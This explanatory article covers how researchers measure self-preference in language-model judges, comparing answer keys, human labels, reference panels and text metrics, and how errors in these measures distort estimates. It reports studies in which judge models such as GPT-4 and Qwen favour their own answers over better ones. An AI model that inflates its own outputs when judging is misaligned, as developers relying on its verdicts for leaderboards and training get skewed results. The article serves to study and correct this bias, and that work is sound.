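# Proxy robustness of language-model judges

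## What a quality measure does in a test of a language-model judge

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers who want to compare two models need somebody to read thousands of answers and say which are better. People do this slowly and at some cost, so developers increasingly use another language model, called a judge. The judge's verdicts are used to rank models on leaderboards and to train new models, so a skew in the verdicts can harm both.

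One suspected bias is self-preference, in which a judge favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. Measuring it requires first establishing how much support the answers deserve.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the formats that later studies still use. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a mark. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing many models takes many judgements. Single marks require fewer judgements, but they may not show small differences between answers and tend to change more when the tester changes the judge.

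A pairwise verdict is usually based on a probability. The tester instructs the judge to reply with "A" or "B", reads the probability the model assigns to each letter, and rescales the two to sum to one.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question in a test set twice, so that the two answers were nearly interchangeable, and showed every pair to several judges in both orders. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 newer judges and measured how far the share of wins for one position strayed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Recent models can still favor one position when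 the answers are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

Most of these reversals happen when the two texts are close in quality, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found for six small judges. It also found that the bias doesn't always favour the same position. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed its verdict, it favoured the text shown first 97% of the time on school reading passages but only 3% of the time on student essays. A tester therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the first text's score.

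The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and combine the results, but researchers combine them differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both orders, and treat inconsistent results as a tie. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) averages the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, which is a win, but Zheng and colleagues would record a tie because the two results are inconsistent. Two teams with identical verdicts could therefore publish different win rates, even before accounting for the quality of the answers.

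Swapping the order of the two answers counters position bias because each answer appears once in each position. It does not counter self-preference, because changing the order doesn't change which answer the judge wrote.

### What a 70% win rate leaves open

A hypothetical judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. An even split would be 50, so its raw self-preference, or uncorrected gap, is 20 points.

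Knowing the true quality of every answer would show whether the judge's 70% reflects self-preference. If the judge's answers were better on 70 questions, it did not favour itself beyond what their quality justified. If they were better on only 50, all 20 extra points are self-preference. If they were better on 80, the judge underrated itself by 10 points, even though it appeared to favour itself.

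A judge can also award itself the right number of wins while making mistakes on individual questions. Suppose its answer was better on 70 of 100 questions and it awarded itself 70 wins, but only 60 of those wins were on questions where its answer was better. The other 10 were among the 30 where its answer was worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) splits the net gap between awarded and deserved wins into unearned credit minus unrecognised merit. Here each is 10 points, so the gap is zero. Yet the harmful self-preference rate, or how often the judge picks its own answer when the other one is better, is 10 out of 30, or a third. A new quality measure can change one of these quantities without changing the other, so a tester has to say which one a finding is about.

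The early studies ran into this problem. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the team had little data, so they declined to conclude that "self-enhancement bias" existed. A year later Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further to raise or lower this ability, and self-preference scores rose roughly in line with self-recognition. They had no independent measure of which summaries were better, a limitation they acknowledged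 and Wataoka and colleagues later pointed out.

They did offer an indirect argument that needs no quality measure. When two judges compare the same pairs of summaries, one written by each judge, their self-preference scores should add up to one if both are right. The scores added up to more than one, so on at least some articles each judge must have preferred its own summary, and they cannot both have been right.

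The cause remains unclear, though. For example, model A might write the better summary 80% of the time and judge perfectly, while model B can't tell good from bad and picks at random. A would then pick its own summary 80% of the time and B would pick its own 50% of the time. The total is 130% because B can't recognise when A's summary is better, even though neither model favours its own work. So a high rate of own-answer picks can come from good writing, favouritism or poor judging, and the early experiments could not fully separate these causes.

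### True quality and its stand-in

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem into symbols. Each answer $r$ has a true quality $Q(r)$, and the judge's internal score for it is roughly $Q(r)$ plus a bias. Write $\delta$ for the difference in true quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and $b$ for the judge's bias toward its own answer. The probability that the judge picks itself is then

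$$P(\text{own}) = \sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. The judge's picks depend only on the sum $\delta + b$, so it picks its own answer 70% of the time if $\delta = 0.85$ and it has no bias, or if the answers are equally good and $b = 0.85$. More questions would make the 70% more precise but would not help divide the 0.85 between merit and bias.

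An unbiased judge would pick the answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, so Chen, Wang and colleagues define self-preference as $\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$, averaged over questions. Nobody can observe $\delta$, so testers replace it with a quality measure, such as an answer key, human labels or the combined vote of a reference panel (several other models, none of them under test). In one of the team's comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose them 54.5% of the time. By that measure, the judge slightly underrated its own answers, although the 52.3% alone could look like mild self-preference.

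The formula makes biases hard to compare in percentage points, because the effect of a given bias depends on the difference in quality between the answers. A bias of 0.85 adds 20 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but only about a third as much when the judge's answers are much better ($\delta = 2$), raising the probability from 88% to about 95%.

Marks on single answers raise the same problem. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) models a judge's mark as a multiple of a reference score from an independent rater, plus a bonus when the answer is the judge's own. In the paper's illustration, the multiple is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25. Two answers with a reference score of 0.5 then get 0.65 if the judge wrote the answer and 0.40 if another model did. If the judge's answers instead have an average reference score of 0.4 and the other model's average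 0.7, the average marks are 0.57 and 0.56, nearly equal despite the bonus.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues also warn against comparing the judge's marks with human marks on the judge's own answers alone. A lenient judge marks everything higher than people do, so the tester also needs the quality measure on the rivals' answers to correct for this leniency.

The reference score is never quite the same as true quality, though all of this treats it as if it were. In one of the datasets Brocai and Becker used, teachers had compared school texts for ease of understanding. Brocai and Becker note that a teacher's opinion of how easy a text is differs from how well pupils understand it. A judge that disagrees with the teachers could therefore be more accurate about the pupils' understanding. Errors in a quality measure pass into the estimate of self-preference, and they may not cancel out.

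The word "proxy" has caused some confusion because papers use it in different senses. In statistics, a proxy is something observable that stands in for something that isn't, as the width of tree rings stands in for past climate. Chen, Wang and colleagues use the word this way, for the panel's verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues use it for another model's answer, which they put in place of the judge's own. They do this because a judge that got a question wrong may be guessing when it compares answers to that question (the coin-tossing problem). If it supports another model's wrong answer as often as its own, its support for its own is not evidence of favouritism. "Matched answer" is a clearer name for the substitute, and it leaves "proxy" free for quality measures. Finding a match still requires a quality measure, because only that can show the tester that both answers have the same outcome.

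### What can stay the same when the measure changes

Since no stand-in is perfect, the natural check is to replace it and see whether the finding survives. "Survives" can mean several things:

- The sign holds if the judge favours itself under both measures, or undersells itself under both.
- The size holds if the two estimates differ by less than some margin, which the tester should choose beforehand.
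- The statistical verdict holds if both estimates are distinguishable from zero, or neither is.
- The ordering holds if the judges line up the same way from most to least self-preferring.

These can differ. Here are invented estimates of two judges' self-preference, in percentage points, each with a margin of error of ±4 points.

| | Answer key | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +12 | +3 |
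| Judge B | +8 | +6 |

Every number is positive, so the sign holds for both judges. But Judge A's estimate falls by three quarters under human labels, and its range then includes zero, so A fails on size and on the statistical verdict. Judge B passes on the verdict, and on size if the tester allows a difference of 3 points. The ordering does not hold, because A looks worse than B by the answer key but better by the human labels.

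The reversal in the ordering of A and B may be noise. If the errors are independent, a difference between two of these estimates has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and A and B are never more than 4 points apart under either measure. The fall from 12 to 3 is too large to dismiss as noise. Proxy robustness means that a finding keeps its sign, approximate size and ordering of judges when the quality measure changes. The definition excludes statistical significance because it depends on the number of questions as well as on the judge, but a tester should still report it.

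Correcting for answer quality changes which current models appear to favour themselves most. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model score and rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, the highest raw rate of the eight. The eight judges together also ranked Opus first, so much of this preference was probably deserved. To correct for quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. By this measure, all eight judges favour themselves, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing so most and Opus fourth.

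When the team repeated the comparison with scores out of five, the results for two judges changed sign. GPT-5.6 Terra placed its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower. A judge that marks everybody strictly would produce both numbers. The same seven models supplied the opinions behind the correction each time, and recording those opinions as scores instead of ranks was enough to reverse Terra's result. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known whether either version agrees with a human quality measure.

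A tester collects the answers, has the judge compare them in both orders and calculates raw self-preference. The tester then chooses a quality measure, uses it to correct the raw figure and estimates how far errors in that measure could have moved the result. Next, the tester repeats the analysis with a second measure on the same answers and runs a comparison with matched answers. The tester should report the estimates under each measure side by side, with margins of error, and state separately whether the sign, size, statistical verdict and ordering held.

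## Choosing the first quality measure

To correct raw self-preference, a tester must first choose a proxy for answer quality. Published studies have used answer keys, human labels, reference panels, and text metrics, which score an answer by its similarity to a human-written text. The choice affects what a study concludes. One study that used answer keys found that larger judges were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong, while another that used a reference panel found that larger judges showed less self-preference. Both findings can be true because the studies used different proxies and also counted different things.

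### Answer keys

An answer key works for questions that have one right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues used three sets: MATH500, which contains mathematics problems; 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge; and MBPP+, which asks for short Python functions that can be run against test cases. Eleven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen series acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so differences between judges can't come from some having weaker opponents. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.)

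The team reported three ratios:

- The self-preference ratio is the share of all questions on which the judge picks its own answer. It needs no key.
- The legitimate self-preference ratio covers questions where only one answer is right and the judge picked its own. It is the share of those picks in which the judge's answer was the right one.
- The harmful self-preference rate is the one defined earlier, with the key deciding which answer is better. It covers only questions where the judge's answer is wrong and the opponent's is right.

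These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge, averaged over the seven opponents:

| | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference ratio | 55.2% | 52.5% | 30.7% |
| Legitimate self-preference ratio | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Harmful self-preference rate | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

On MATH500, 97% of the judge's picks were legitimate and its harmful rate was 86%. Both can be true because the two figures have different denominators. For example, a judge's answer might be the only right one on 290 questions, and its opponent's the only right one on 10. If the judge picks its own answer on 280 of the 290 and 8 of the 10, then 280 of those 288 picks are legitimate, or 97%, but its harmful rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. This bias would hardly change a leaderboard, but the judge would still be a poor choice for catching its own mistakes.

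Harmful rates are also computed from few questions. If a judge and its opponent each get 90% of 500 questions right and their errors are independent, the judge is wrong and the opponent right on only 45. A harmful rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. A judge that is right 95% of the time, facing an opponent that is right 30% of the time, would leave only seven or eight such questions. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate was exactly 100% against five of the seven opponents, which suggests very small counts. The average gives each opponent equal weight regardless of the count and hides a wide range. On MMLU, the rate was 20.7% against GPT-4o and 100% against Llama-3.2-1B.

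The published ratios don't all seem to count the same verdicts, either. Against Mistral-7B on MATH500, the small judge Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer on just 8 questions (1.6%), and its legitimate ratio was 100%. That means none of those picks were harmful, but its harmful rate was 71.4%. The harmful rate must include verdicts that the other two ratios leave out, probably those that changed when the answers swapped places. Comparing harmful rates across studies requires checking how each study treats these reversals.

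Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that stronger models have more trouble recognising when they are wrong. The Qwen judges fit this fairly well, with a harmful rate on MATH500 of 57.5% at 3B and 86.2% at 72B. The Llama judges fit it less well, since their harmful rate on MBPP+ was almost the same for Llama-3.2-3B (44.4%) and Llama-3.3-70B (44.1%).

An answer key can show that a judge picked a wrong answer, but not why. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step before judging, its harmful rate on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. The authorship of the answers had not changed, so much of the original rate probably came from the judge failing to notice errors. Because of this problem, Roytburg and colleagues re-analysed earlier examples of self-preference and found that only 51% remained statistically significant. Errors in the key can also inflate the harmful rate, because a judge that correctly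 prefers its own answer will appear to have picked the worse one.

When both answers are right, the key treats them as equal, even if one is clear and the other barely readable. A judge could pick its own answer on every such question without raising its harmful rate, though it would gain on any leaderboard that counted those wins. The tester can't call all of those picks bias, because the judge's answer may have been clearer. The prompts for MATH500 and MMLU asked judges to evaluate the "quality" of the answers, which could reasonably include clarity. The MBPP+ prompt asked which function was more accurate, which is much closer to what the test cases measure.

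Using an existing answer key takes almost no effort, while writing a new one takes expert time. To check a key, someone should solve a random sample of the questions without seeing the key, plus an extra sample of those where the judge looks wrong and the opponent right. They should also read some of the answers that the scoring program rejected. In the mathematics test, models had to put the final answer inside a special marker, and a program that checks only the marker will reject a correct answer written elsewhere.

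### Human labels

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so the obvious way to judge quality is to ask people which answer they prefer. Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. The judges were eight models whose answers were already in the data. All eight are now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly for its method.

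The method comes from research on fairness in automated decisions. A hiring program satisfies "equal opportunity" if it accepts the same share of qualified applicants from every group. Here the applicants are answers, the groups are "written by the judge" and "written by another model", and an answer is qualified if people preferred it. The bias is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

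$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other}).$$

The counts for GPT-4 were:

| | GPT-4 picked its own | GPT-4 picked the other |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference gives it a bias of 0.52, the highest among the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also had a clear positive bias, while three other judges had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

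Another fairness rule, demographic parity, requires a program to accept the same share of applicants from each group, whether or not they are qualified. Applied to judges, it would require GPT-4 to pick its own answer half the time, even against much weaker models. Wataoka and colleagues chose equal opportunity because developers use judges to replace human raters, so agreement with people matters most. They acknowledge that if the human votes are biased, the measure will have the same bias.

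The same 2,238 verdicts can support very different headlines:

| What the tester compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks of own and other answers, ignoring human votes (demographic parity) | 89.9% − 10.1% | 79.8 points |
| Agreement with people on wins and on losses (equal opportunity) | 94.5% − 42.5% | 52.0 points |
| GPT-4's win rate by its own verdicts and by human votes | 89.9% − 87.6% | 2.3 points |

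The last figure is small because GPT-4's errors for and against itself largely cancel. GPT-4 gave itself 160 wins that people had given to the other model, and gave the other model 108 wins that people had given to GPT-4. The net gain is 52 wins out of 2,238, but the harmful self-preference rate is 160 out of 278, or 58%.

Even the 52 points may not all be self-preference. GPT-4 was far stronger than most of its opponents, so it may have won by wide margins and lost by narrow ones. In that case, an unbiased judge that agreed with people on 95% of wide-margin comparisons and 60% of narrow ones would have a measured bias of 0.35 (0.95 − 0.60). To rule this out, a tester could ask people how much better the preferred answer was, then compare the judge's agreement with them on wins and losses of similar size.

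Human votes also reflect taste. In one example from the study, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues considered both answers good and attributed the different choices to style. Style can also affect whole rankings. When LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, adjusted its ranking for the length and formatting of answers in August 2024, the order of the models changed. Whether to make that adjustment depends on whether the tester counts good formatting as part of quality, but adjusted and unadjusted votes are different quality measures either way.

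Chen, Wei and colleagues also reported that their findings held in an experiment with data from this site. This is useful evidence that harmful self-preference isn't confined to mathematics and code, though "harmful" here means that the judge disagreed with voters, who may have cared about different things.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and reusing old ones limits which models a tester can study. Wataoka and colleagues wanted to include the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3, but their dataset had no human votes on those models' answers. So they could only have the two models judge other models' texts, which can't reveal self-preference directly. To check human labels, a tester should have several people label the same pairs without knowing who wrote the answers, and report how often they agree. For specialist questions, some of the labellers should be experts.

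The study also suggests an explanation for self-preference that affects the choice of measure. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' picks with human votes in each group. Four of the six models they could test this way favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most of them treated their own answers and other models' answers about equally. These judges may therefore have favoured familiar writing in general, and their own was the most familiar. If so, models that learned from similar data could share the preference, which is a concern if more models replace the human voters.

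### Reference panels

A panel of models can judge any kind of question and costs far less than human judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a panel of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 examples from each of three datasets, which covered general instructions (AlpacaEval), German-to-English translation and questions that invite false answers.

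Their measure, the DBG score (short for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge"), is the average of $\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)$ given earlier, with the panel's verdicts in place of the unknown $\sigma(\delta)$. But each panel member may have a bias of its own toward the judge's answer. Writing $\bar b_{\text{panel}}$ for the average of these and $\bar b$ for the judge's average bias, the estimate for small biases is roughly

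$$\widehat{\text{DBG}} \approx \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(\delta)]\,(\bar b-\bar b_{\text{panel}}).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions, and $\sigma'(\delta)$ is the slope of the curve, which is largest when the answers are equally good. The formula shows that the score measures the judge's bias relative to the panel's. If the answers are equally good and the judge has a bias of 0.4, its true self-preference is about 10 points. If the panel has a bias of 0.3 toward the same answers, the estimate is only 2.4 points.

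The method therefore assumes that the panel's biases are small or cancel out. It also assumes that a judge's bias is mostly unrelated to the difference in quality, that the judge is biased only toward its own answers, and that its internal score is roughly true quality plus bias.

That last assumption fails for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad. The team's largest reported score, 41.7 points, was for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If a panel gave such a model 8% of the wins and the model picked at random, it would give itself 50%, for a DBG score of 42 points without any favouritism. The score for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was 2.1 points, and the team concluded that larger models are less biased, but they may just be better at judging.

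This also helps reconcile the panel results with the harmful rates from answer keys. A large model whose answer is worse on 5% of questions, and which picks its own answer on 86% of those, would gain 4.3 points of undeserved wins. Overlooking fewer than one in twenty of the wins it deserves would be enough to lose about as much, leaving its DBG score close to zero. Roytburg and colleagues make the related objection that the panel method does not separate harmful from legitimate self-preference.

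When differences are small, the choice of reference can change the sign of the measured bias. In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins, while its rival, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave them 50.0% and the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen therefore overrates itself by 2.3 points relative to the rival but underrates itself by 2.2 points relative to the panel. The rival is a poor reference because any preference it has for its own answers lowers Qwen's share and makes Qwen look biased. However, neither difference is probably distinguishable from zero. With 500 questions, a gap of 2.3 points is statistically significant only if the two sets of verdicts differ on fewer than about 7% of the questions.

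The team's results also include an example of the problem with percentage points described earlier. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave itself 62.8% of the wins and the panel gave it 60.2%, a difference of 2.6 points. (The paper's text attributes this figure to the 72B model, but its table shows it is for the 32B model.) QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, gave itself 93.0% and the panel gave it 92.4%, a difference of only 0.6 points. But if the win rates are treated as probabilities and converted back to the scale of $b$, the two biases are nearly the same, at about 0.11 and 0.09.

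Chen, Wang and colleagues checked the panel by having people compare answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 100 instructions. People preferred the larger model 63% of the time, and the panel preferred it 66% of the time. People and the panel agreed on 74% of the pairs. The team took this as validation, but it only weakly supports the small biases they report.

Each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. People and the panel judged the same pairs, so it is better to calculate the margin of error on the 3-point difference from their 26 disagreements. That margin is about 10 points, so the panel could be overrating the larger model by 13 points or underrating it by 7. Several of the reported biases are under 5 points, which is smaller than the margin. At this rate of disagreement, the team would have needed about 1,100 pairs to reduce the margin to 3 points.

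The agreement figure is also less impressive than it looks, because two raters voting at random with the same overall shares would agree 54% of the time. The numbers are slightly inconsistent too. Without ties, 26 disagreements can split 14 to 12 or 15 to 11, which would put the two win rates 2 or 4 points apart, but never 3. Ties, or an average over several annotators, might explain the mismatch.

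Both models in the human check belong to the Llama series, whereas the self-preference tests often compare models from different series. Even a larger sample of the same pairs would not reveal any panel bias towards the way Qwen models write. The check should therefore use the same kinds of pairs as the study. The panel also may not be fully independent of the Gemma models under test, because Google developed both them and Gemini-1.5-Flash, which is on the panel.

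One of the team's later experiments happens to test how much the panel's membership matters. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the answers in a new style, so the team removed it from the panel. Before any rewriting, the two remaining members gave DBG scores of 3.3 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and 18.7 for that of Llama-3.1-8B. With all three members, the team had reported 0.4 and 21.6 for what appears to be the same comparison. The scores moved 2.9 points in opposite directions, as they should if the smaller panel gave the 70B model a win rate 2.9 points lower. Removing one panel member left the 8B model's score large, but took the 70B model from almost no self-preference to a score that a reader might take seriously.

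After the rewriting, the 8B model's score dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The team reports that the rewriting barely changed the content, so much of the original score seems to have come from style. This fits the idea that judges score familiar writing higher, and it makes a stylistic bias shared by the judge and the panel a practical concern.

Adding panel members helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each pick the better answer 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same pairs, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Testers should report each panel member's results alongside the combined vote, and repeat the calculation with each member left out in turn. A three-member panel comparing one pair of models on 500 questions, with the answers shown in both orders, makes 3,000 judgements.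 That takes little compute, but every additional pair of models requires new judgements.

### Text metrics

Datasets for translation and summarisation often include a reference text written by a person, so another option is a metric that compares a model's output with that reference. BLEU, an older metric, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. BLEURT uses a trained language model to estimate how well the output conveys the meaning of the reference, so it can give a high score even when the wording differs.

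*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) belongs to this tradition. It is about models that revise their own output, which, according to the paper's full title, amplifies their bias toward that output. Wataoka and colleagues describe the method used in this line of work. The judge scores each text separately, and the tester compares those scores with the scores from a reference-based metric such as BLEURT. A rise in the judge's scores without a matching rise in the metric's is evidence of bias.

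A metric costs little to run, gives the same result every time and can score thousands of outputs without anybody reading them. Each answer's score also doesn't depend on the other answers, so the tester can add a new model without repeating old comparisons. The main weakness is that a metric can give a good answer a low score because its wording differs from the reference. If the reference translation is "The meeting was postponed", then "They put the meeting off" is also correct, but BLEU would penalise it heavily because the two share few words. BLEURT should do better, but as a trained model it can have its own biases, including some that the judge shares.

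The problem gets worse as tasks become more open-ended. A request for advice or a short story has no single reference text, so a response's similarity to one good answer is weak evidence of its quality. Wataoka and colleagues criticise the earlier studies because relying on these metrics limited them to narrow tasks that don't represent how people use chatbots.

The judge's marks and the metric may also use different scales, so the tester has to convert one to the other before subtracting. The conversion requires outputs from other models as well as the judge's own, as with the lenient judge described earlier.

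To check a metric, the tester can have people rate a sample of outputs from every model in the study, and should compare the metric with their ratings separately for each model. A metric can correlate highly with human ratings overall, and track quality well within each model's outputs, but still underrate one model throughout because that model's wording is further from the references. That error would look like self-preference in that model's own verdicts.

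### Which to use first

The best first measure is the one closest to the judge's intended use. If developers will use the judge to train a model on mathematics, an answer key is the natural choice, and the harmful rate shows how often the judge would reward the model's own errors. If the judge will rank general chatbots, human labels are closer to the goal, and the net gap in win rates shows how far the ranking would shift. A panel makes sense when no answer key exists and the budget covers only a small sample of human labels. Those labels should then be used to check the panel on the pairs that matter most. Text metrics are best limited to tasks with good references.

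The judge's prompt also has to match the quality measure. If a judge is told to pick the more helpful answer, it may reasonably choose a different answer from a key that records only correctness, and it would be a mistake to count that difference as bias.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests | Differences between two right or two wrong answers; why the judge erred | Very low if a key exists; expert time to write one | Solve a sample of questions again; read answers that the scoring program rejected |
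| Human labels | Which answer people prefer, including on open-ended requests | Errors that the labellers don't notice; whether they voted for content or style | High, and new models need new labels | Have several people label the same pairs; compare results with and without an adjustment for length and formatting |
| Reference panel | The combined preference of several other models on any task | Biases and errors that the panel shares with the judge | Low, but each new pair of models needs new verdicts | Compare with human labels on the same kinds of pairs; leave out one member at a time |
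| Text metric | Similarity to a text that a person wrote | Good answers that differ from the reference; most open-ended tasks | Very low once references exist | Compare with human ratings separately for each model |

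## Working out how far a flawed measure could mislead

Every quality measure makes mistakes, and a tester can calculate how those mistakes affect an estimate of self-preference. The effect depends on whether the tester corrects for quality by regression, by subtracting one win rate from another, or by counting verdicts only on questions where the judge's answer was worse. With all three methods, purely random errors make an unbiased judge that writes good answers look biased towards its own answers. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented unless they come from a named study.

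### Regression on a noisy score

For single answers, Spiliopoulou and colleagues' model of a judge's mark $S$ can be written in terms of true quality $Q$:

$$S = \beta Q + \gamma\cdot\text{own} + \text{noise}.$$

Here "own" is 1 for the judge's answers and 0 for everyone else's. The judge adds $\beta$ marks per unit of quality, and $\gamma$ is its self-preference. In place of $Q$, the tester has a measure

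$$M = Q + \text{error} + \kappa\cdot\text{own}.$$

The error is random and averages zero. The term $\kappa$ is any extra credit the measure gives to the judge's answers, for example because the human labellers like that model's style.

The reliability $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in $M$ that comes from $Q$, calculated separately for the judge's answers and for the others. If, in each group, true quality has a variance of 0.6 and the error has a variance of 0.4, $\lambda$ is 0.6.

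The regression of $S$ on $M$ and "own" then works like this:

1. It finds how steeply the judge's marks rise with the measure within each group. Random error spreads out the values of $M$ without affecting the marks, so the slope flattens from $\beta$ to $\beta\lambda$.
2. It compares the two groups. If the judge's answers are truly better by $\Delta$ on average, they get $\beta\Delta + \gamma$ more marks, and they score $\Delta + \kappa$ higher on the measure.
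3. It credits quality with the slope times the measured gap, $\beta\lambda(\Delta+\kappa)$, and attributes the rest to authorship.

With enough data, the estimate of self-preference therefore tends to

$$\hat\gamma \to \gamma + \beta(1-\lambda)\Delta - \beta\lambda\kappa.$$

Here is what that means for a judge with no self-preference at all ($\gamma = 0$), when $\beta = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 0.5$:

| Reliability $\lambda$ | Extra credit $\kappa$ | Estimated self-preference |
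|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.176 |

The judge's answers deserve 0.40 more marks than the others. At a reliability of 0.6, the regression attributes only 0.24 of that difference to quality, and the remaining 0.16 looks like favouritism. In the last row, the measure overrates the judge's answers, so the regression corrects too much and the judge appears to mark its own answers too low. In that case, a judge with a real self-preference of 0.176 would look fair.

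Random error doesn't bias the estimate if the two groups are equally good on average, because $\Delta$ is then zero. If the judge's answers are worse than the others, random error makes the judge look less self-preferring than it is. In a study of several unbiased judges, the judges that write the best answers would therefore tend to appear the most self-preferring. Noise in a control variable can create a false effect as well as hide a real one, though testers sometimes assume it can only hide one. A simulation study in epidemiology, *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, warns that such errors can bias the main estimate in either direction.

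Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use a textbook example to show the problem. Hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, so the two are correlated (0.49 in their simulation of 120 days). Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to about zero. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings left a spurious link 92% of the time. In a test of self-preference, quality is the confounder, as temperature is in this example.

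A larger sample makes this worse because it narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. A false bias of 0.04 that would look like noise in a small study becomes statistically significant in a large one. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 observations and a reliability of 0.8, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% of the time.

### Subtracting one win rate from another

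With pairwise verdicts, a tester can estimate self-preference by taking the win rate a judge gives itself and subtracting the win rate the measure gives it. The DBG score does this with a panel as the measure. Suppose the judge's answers are better on 70 of 100 questions, and the measure picks the wrong winner on a random 20% of questions. It correctly records 56 of the 70 wins and counts 6 of the 30 losses as wins, for a total of 62. A perfect judge gives itself 70 wins, so it appears to favour itself by 8 percentage points.

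For a true win rate $w$ and an error rate $\varepsilon$, a perfect judge appears to overrate its own answers by $\varepsilon(2w-1)$. With a 20% error rate, this false gap is zero when the models are evenly matched and 16 points when the judge's answers win 90% of the time. If they win only 30% of the time, the judge appears to underrate them by 8 points.

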